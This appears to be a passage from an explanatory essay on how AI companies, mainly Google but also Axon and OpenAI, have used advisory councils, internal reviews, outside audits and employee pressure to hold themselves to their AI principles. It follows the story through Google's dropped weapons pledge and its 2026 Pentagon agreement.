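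Google's advisory council on the right to be forgotten had several advantages over ATEAC. Its question was narrow, and Google could not avoid it, because a court had ruled and tens of thousands of people had already asked for removals. The law already required Google to act, so the council did not need binding power. Schmidt and Drummond could also take the advice straight back to the company, although having them as members made the council less independent. An advisory council can evidently do its job when the company must act and doesn't know how. This council finished its work, but that does not show that Google followed its advice.

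Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, went further than Google in several respects. Its AI ethics board of outsiders ran for three years. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus travel expenses and $5,000 for each meeting attended. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, gave the board staff support and helped with research and drafting. The board had only two official meetings a year, but its members were in contact with the company between meetings, and it published two annual reports.

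None of this obliged Axon to consult the board. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without asking the board first, and most of the members resigned. Schuett and colleagues put the number at nine out of eleven. Nine people signed the resignation statement, but the total of eleven is less certain because it comes from the board's first report, in 2019, and the membership may have changed by 2022.

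Axon had therefore dealt with two of the complaints about ATEAC, pay and published reports, yet its board still failed when it mattered most. The members did not even get the right to be heard, which is the only power an advisory board has. A written rule requiring Axon to consult the board before announcing a new weapon would have secured that right without giving anyone a veto. The members' only remaining means of pressure was to resign in public, which they could do only once. Later that year Axon announced a different council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

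OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a council of eight experts on mental health and technology in October 2025. In OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company was more candid than Google had been about who would decide. The members would advise and ask questions, but "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It also gave an example of advice that it had taken. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about parental controls, and they influenced which controls it built first and the tone of the messages it sends to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. (OpenAI later listed only six members on the same page, without explaining the change.)

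The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The council unanimously warned against this, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way in. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued the work. The fear about children was well founded, because at one point the company's age checks mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* put the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so that error rate would let in around 12 million.

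In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from those three groups. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) gave more weight to money, since business customers were a clearer source of revenue and had no use for erotica. OpenAI had also struggled to keep bestiality and incest out of the system's output. It dropped its video app Sora in the same week.

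The council's early warning was right, but it was not enough to stop the project until employees and investors also opposed the project and stopping suited OpenAI's commercial interests. The warning may have helped persuade the employees and investors, though nobody has shown that it did. The public learned of the warning only because a newspaper reported it. Under the rule Piper proposed for Google, the council would have published its objection, and OpenAI would have had to respond while still building the feature.

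## What held Google to its principles after the council

Google still had its AI Principles after it dissolved the council, but no outsider had a regular part in applying them. Whether they would last depended on how credible a commitment they were. A commitment is credible when people believe it because breaking it would harm whoever made it or because someone else can enforce it. A homeowner who borrows against her house makes a credible commitment to repay, since the bank can take the house if she stops. The bank would have less reason to rely on her word alone, even if she were just as sincere.

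A company will be tempted to break a promise when the gain is larger than the likely penalty, which depends on whether anyone would find out and what they could do about it. It can also rewrite its own promise without anyone else's consent. After April 2019, Google's own reviewers, the specialists it hired, and its employees were the people who might have deterred it from breaking or rewriting the AI Principles.

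### Internal review

Google already had three internal bodies when it announced the external council (9to5Google, 2019). A responsible innovation team handled daily work and initial assessments, senior experts from Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave specialist advice, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Jen Gennai, who had co-written the AI Principles, founded the responsible innovation team in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

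Any team at Google could ask for a review. In *The AI Principles Review Process*, Google compares its method to case law because reviewers apply precedents, such as the decision on face recognition, and new decisions can become precedents. This makes a promise a little harder to break, since a manager who wants an exception has to explain why her case is different.

In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google's cloud business to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a review committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid, discussed the project for weeks and voted unanimously against it. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat discrimination against people of colour, and it barred all deals involving creditworthiness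 until the problem was solved.

The executive council also held back new services for reading emotions that year, partly because people in different cultures connect the same facial expression with different feelings. A second cloud committee then began reviewing a service Google had sold since 2015 that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

These refusals, which came after the council had ended, are the best evidence that the AI Principles constrained Google. The public learned of them in September 2021, when executives described them to Reuters for a story that Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The executives chose which cases to describe, so nobody outside Google could compare the deals it refused with those it approved. Jascha Galaski, of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, told Reuters that company ethics committees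 might be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but he did not think this was realistic. The ban on credit-scoring products was provisional, and Lemonaid told Google's sales staff that the cloud business hoped to develop them someday.

In 2024 Wired reported that Google had broken up Gennai's responsible innovation team. Google's *Building for our AI future* described that year's changes more favourably. Google had moved some responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing, and was moving others into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be closer to the people who build the models. Reviewers near engineers may well catch problems earlier. But Gennai's team existed to put the AI Principles into practice, and testing whether a model gives dangerous answers is a different job from asking whether Google should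 sell it to a particular customer.

By February 2026, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at DeepMind approved new models and other forums reviewed the products built on them. Google also had an AGI Futures Council to consider artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its members came from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and made recommendations to both. They had far better access to the company's leaders than ATEAC would have had, but were far less independent.

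In the autumn of 2026, Google also planned to transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. Their fear is reasonable, since the team would join people whose job is to defend Google's products to governments.

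### Different ways of getting outside opinions

BSR's assessment of Google's celebrity recognition system, completed in October 2019, is the clearest example of the outside advice Google had promised to find. Film and television companies would use the system to find where famous people appear in their footage.

BSR recommended that Google include only people who had deliberately sought a public role, let them opt out, limit the kinds of footage customers could analyse, and vet each customer. In response, Google planned to sell only to entertainment, media and sports companies, and only for professionally filmed material. This was sensible because BSR thought footage from sources such as closed-circuit television was riskier than mainstream film.

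Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control and published a summary of its main recommendations and Google's planned responses. This is close to what Piper had wanted from ATEAC. However, BSR did not examine data on how well the system performed, and it conceded that Google would struggle to tell whether customers were obeying the terms, because the company could see little of how they used the product.

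Google also chose what BSR would assess, and shareholders complained about this in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI-Driven Advertising Practices* (2024). They pointed out that Google had published an outside assessment of a celebrity recognition tool, and argued that the company's targeted advertising, which affects billions of people and brings in most of its revenue, deserved the same scrutiny. A company that picks the subject of each review can be honest about every product it submits and still leave its main business unexamined.

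Other outsiders have examined Google since. The law firm Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr did a voluntary civil rights audit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025). Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model and got assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. These specialists probably learned more about Google's products than ATEAC's members could have in four meetings. But Google hired or invited each of them for a particular task, which was never to judge whether the company was keeping its AI Principles.

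### Employees as enforcers

Employees are in some ways better placed than any outside adviser to enforce a company's promises, because they can see what it is building and it depends on their work. The petition against James quickly made Google act, but the employees had little control over what it did. They asked Google to remove one member, and it abolished the whole council.

Less than three weeks later, two organisers accused the company of retaliating against them (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Meredith Whittaker, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute, wrote that her role changed after Google said it would disband the council. She said managers told her that to stay at the company, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at the institute. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube,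 wrote that two months after the 2018 walkout, Google told her she would be demoted, and that it reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer.

Google replied that it often reorganises teams and that "there has been no retaliation here". The timing of Whittaker's reassignment is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a motive. Still, other employees could easily have concluded that organising was risky, and ten of them signed the letter saying that retaliation was common.

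The next large dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of AI as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. She had co-written a paper on the biases and carbon emissions of large language models, the kind of system behind Google's search engine. Google wanted the paper retracted or the names of its staff taken off it, and Gebru refused, according to Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*. She left in December 2020. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff she had threatened to leave unless the company met certain conditions. He also said the paper ignored relevant research.

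According to both accounts, Google tried to keep its name off a paper critical of its own technology, and Gebru's employment ended soon after she objected. Her team asked for an apology, a chance for her to return in a more senior job, and a public commitment to academic integrity. They wrote that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests" (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*).

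In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team saw as an ally, resigned that April, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

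The protests that worked had asked Google to give up things that mattered little to its business. The council brought in no revenue, and Project Maven was one contract. Employees had much less success when they asked for lasting power. In 2018 they asked for an employee representative on the board. Two years later Google had not agreed to that or to most of their other demands, though it had stopped forcing them to take workplace claims to arbitration. An employee on the board could have objected each time a manager wanted to reinterpret the AI Principles, but without one, the staff had to start a new protest every time.

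### The pledge against weapons

The 2018 pledge seems to have contributed to Google's decision in October of that year to drop out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge may not have been decisive.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge. In the announcement, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They thought companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. A year later Google said only that it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

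Under the new principles, Google promises to use due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". An employee could check a proposed project against the old list of things Google would not do, but now she has to argue about what the law requires and how much diligence is enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", which is too strong, because international law does forbid some uses of weapons.

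Google's argument about democracies is serious. If their armed forces need good AI to deter aggressors, a company that refuses to help them may do harm. But a company can work with the Pentagon and still list uses it will not allow, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did in its own Pentagon contract. Google's reasons could justify a narrower pledge, but they do not explain why it needed no specific pledge.

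Google broke no contract when it removed the pledge, and it needed nobody's consent. Because Google could cancel the pledge whenever it liked, others had little reason to rely on it.

### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. Employees petitioned the company over immigration enforcement, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, lobbied executives to end the contracts. Google replied that the agencies were using commercially available cloud services. This would have been a fairly good defence even under the 2018 principles, which covered only AI. Turner objected to serving these agencies at all, but Google had never promised to refuse them as customers.

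The dispute over Pentagon work was much closer to the subject of the old pledge. In February the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" for refusing to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its contract. On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within hours, the technology site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

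Google and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

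| | AI Principles, 2018 | AI Principles, 2025 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific ban | Autonomous weapons "should not" use the models without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific ban | Same wording, for domestic mass surveillance |
| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

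Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to contain some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance, but that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Even "lawful" use can come close to mass surveillance. Legal experts say that American agencies can legally buy people's data from brokers and have AI analyse it.

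Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The company also repeated that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

The agreement might not have broken the 2018 pledge. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google had always said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that such models were still too large and slow to run on a weapon like a drone. He worried more about the precedent for later systems. But Google would have struggled to apply the old pledge, because it had given up the right to veto particular uses and may never learn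 what they are.

Google's reviewers could still refuse some military work. Around the same time, the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can refuse a project when the customer describes a weapon in advance, but they have much less to examine when the customer asks for a general-purpose model and keeps its uses secret.

The protest grew to about a thousand signatures by early May, but Google kept the agreement. Several things had changed since Project Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise. The DeepMind researcher said many employees did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Refusing such a deal had also become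 riskier, as Anthropic had found, and Google's rivals had accepted similar terms.

Earlier protests still had some effect. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. This reputation for backing out may have delayed the deal but did not stop it.

Some employees left, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that Mayrhofer called his departure "unavoidable". In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Jeff Dean, who had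 once pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left in August for a different reason. *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that he left on good terms to start a company in which Google is investing.

Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbade her ever to criticise Google, and that staff feared retaliation. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI Principles, gives employees safe ways to raise concerns, and prohibits retaliation. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's interviews, includes both statements. If employees cannot speak freely even after they leave, the public is less likely to hear about a broken promise, which makes the promise easier to break.

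### Whether a surviving council could have prevented this

For Google to consult ATEAC before removing the weapons pledge, the council would have had to last much longer than the single year Google planned, and one member, William Burns, became director of the CIA in 2021. Even if Google had renewed the council every year and asked its opinion, the members might not have objected. Google had chosen them to disagree with one another, and Gibbens, whose company had defence customers, could reasonably have favoured closer work with the Pentagon.

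Members who objected could have resigned in public, which would have embarrassed Google. But the company signed the Pentagon agreement despite objections from hundreds of its employees, whom it needed far more than it needed eight part-time advisers. The members would also have struggled to judge classified work, because they would have needed security clearances to learn what it involved.

There is no good evidence that the council's collapse caused any of these later events. The pledge outlasted the council by almost six years, and in that time Google's reviewers turned down the credit-scoring project. Competition with other companies and pressure from the Trump administration are more direct explanations for the Pentagon agreement. The collapse may have discouraged Google from appointing another public council. Google lists none in its 2026 account of how it governs AI, but it has never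 said that the collapse was the reason.

A council could have helped most early on, by pointing out that Google was free to delete the pledge and asking it to promise notice and a public explanation before doing so. Google could have agreed without giving anyone a veto.

Turner proposed something similar for contracts in 2026. Under his 25-page plan, Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on sensitive deals. Google could overrule the body but would have to report this to its AI staff each year, and it could not dissolve the body without notice. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They had not given him an assessment by the time Google signed with the Pentagon.
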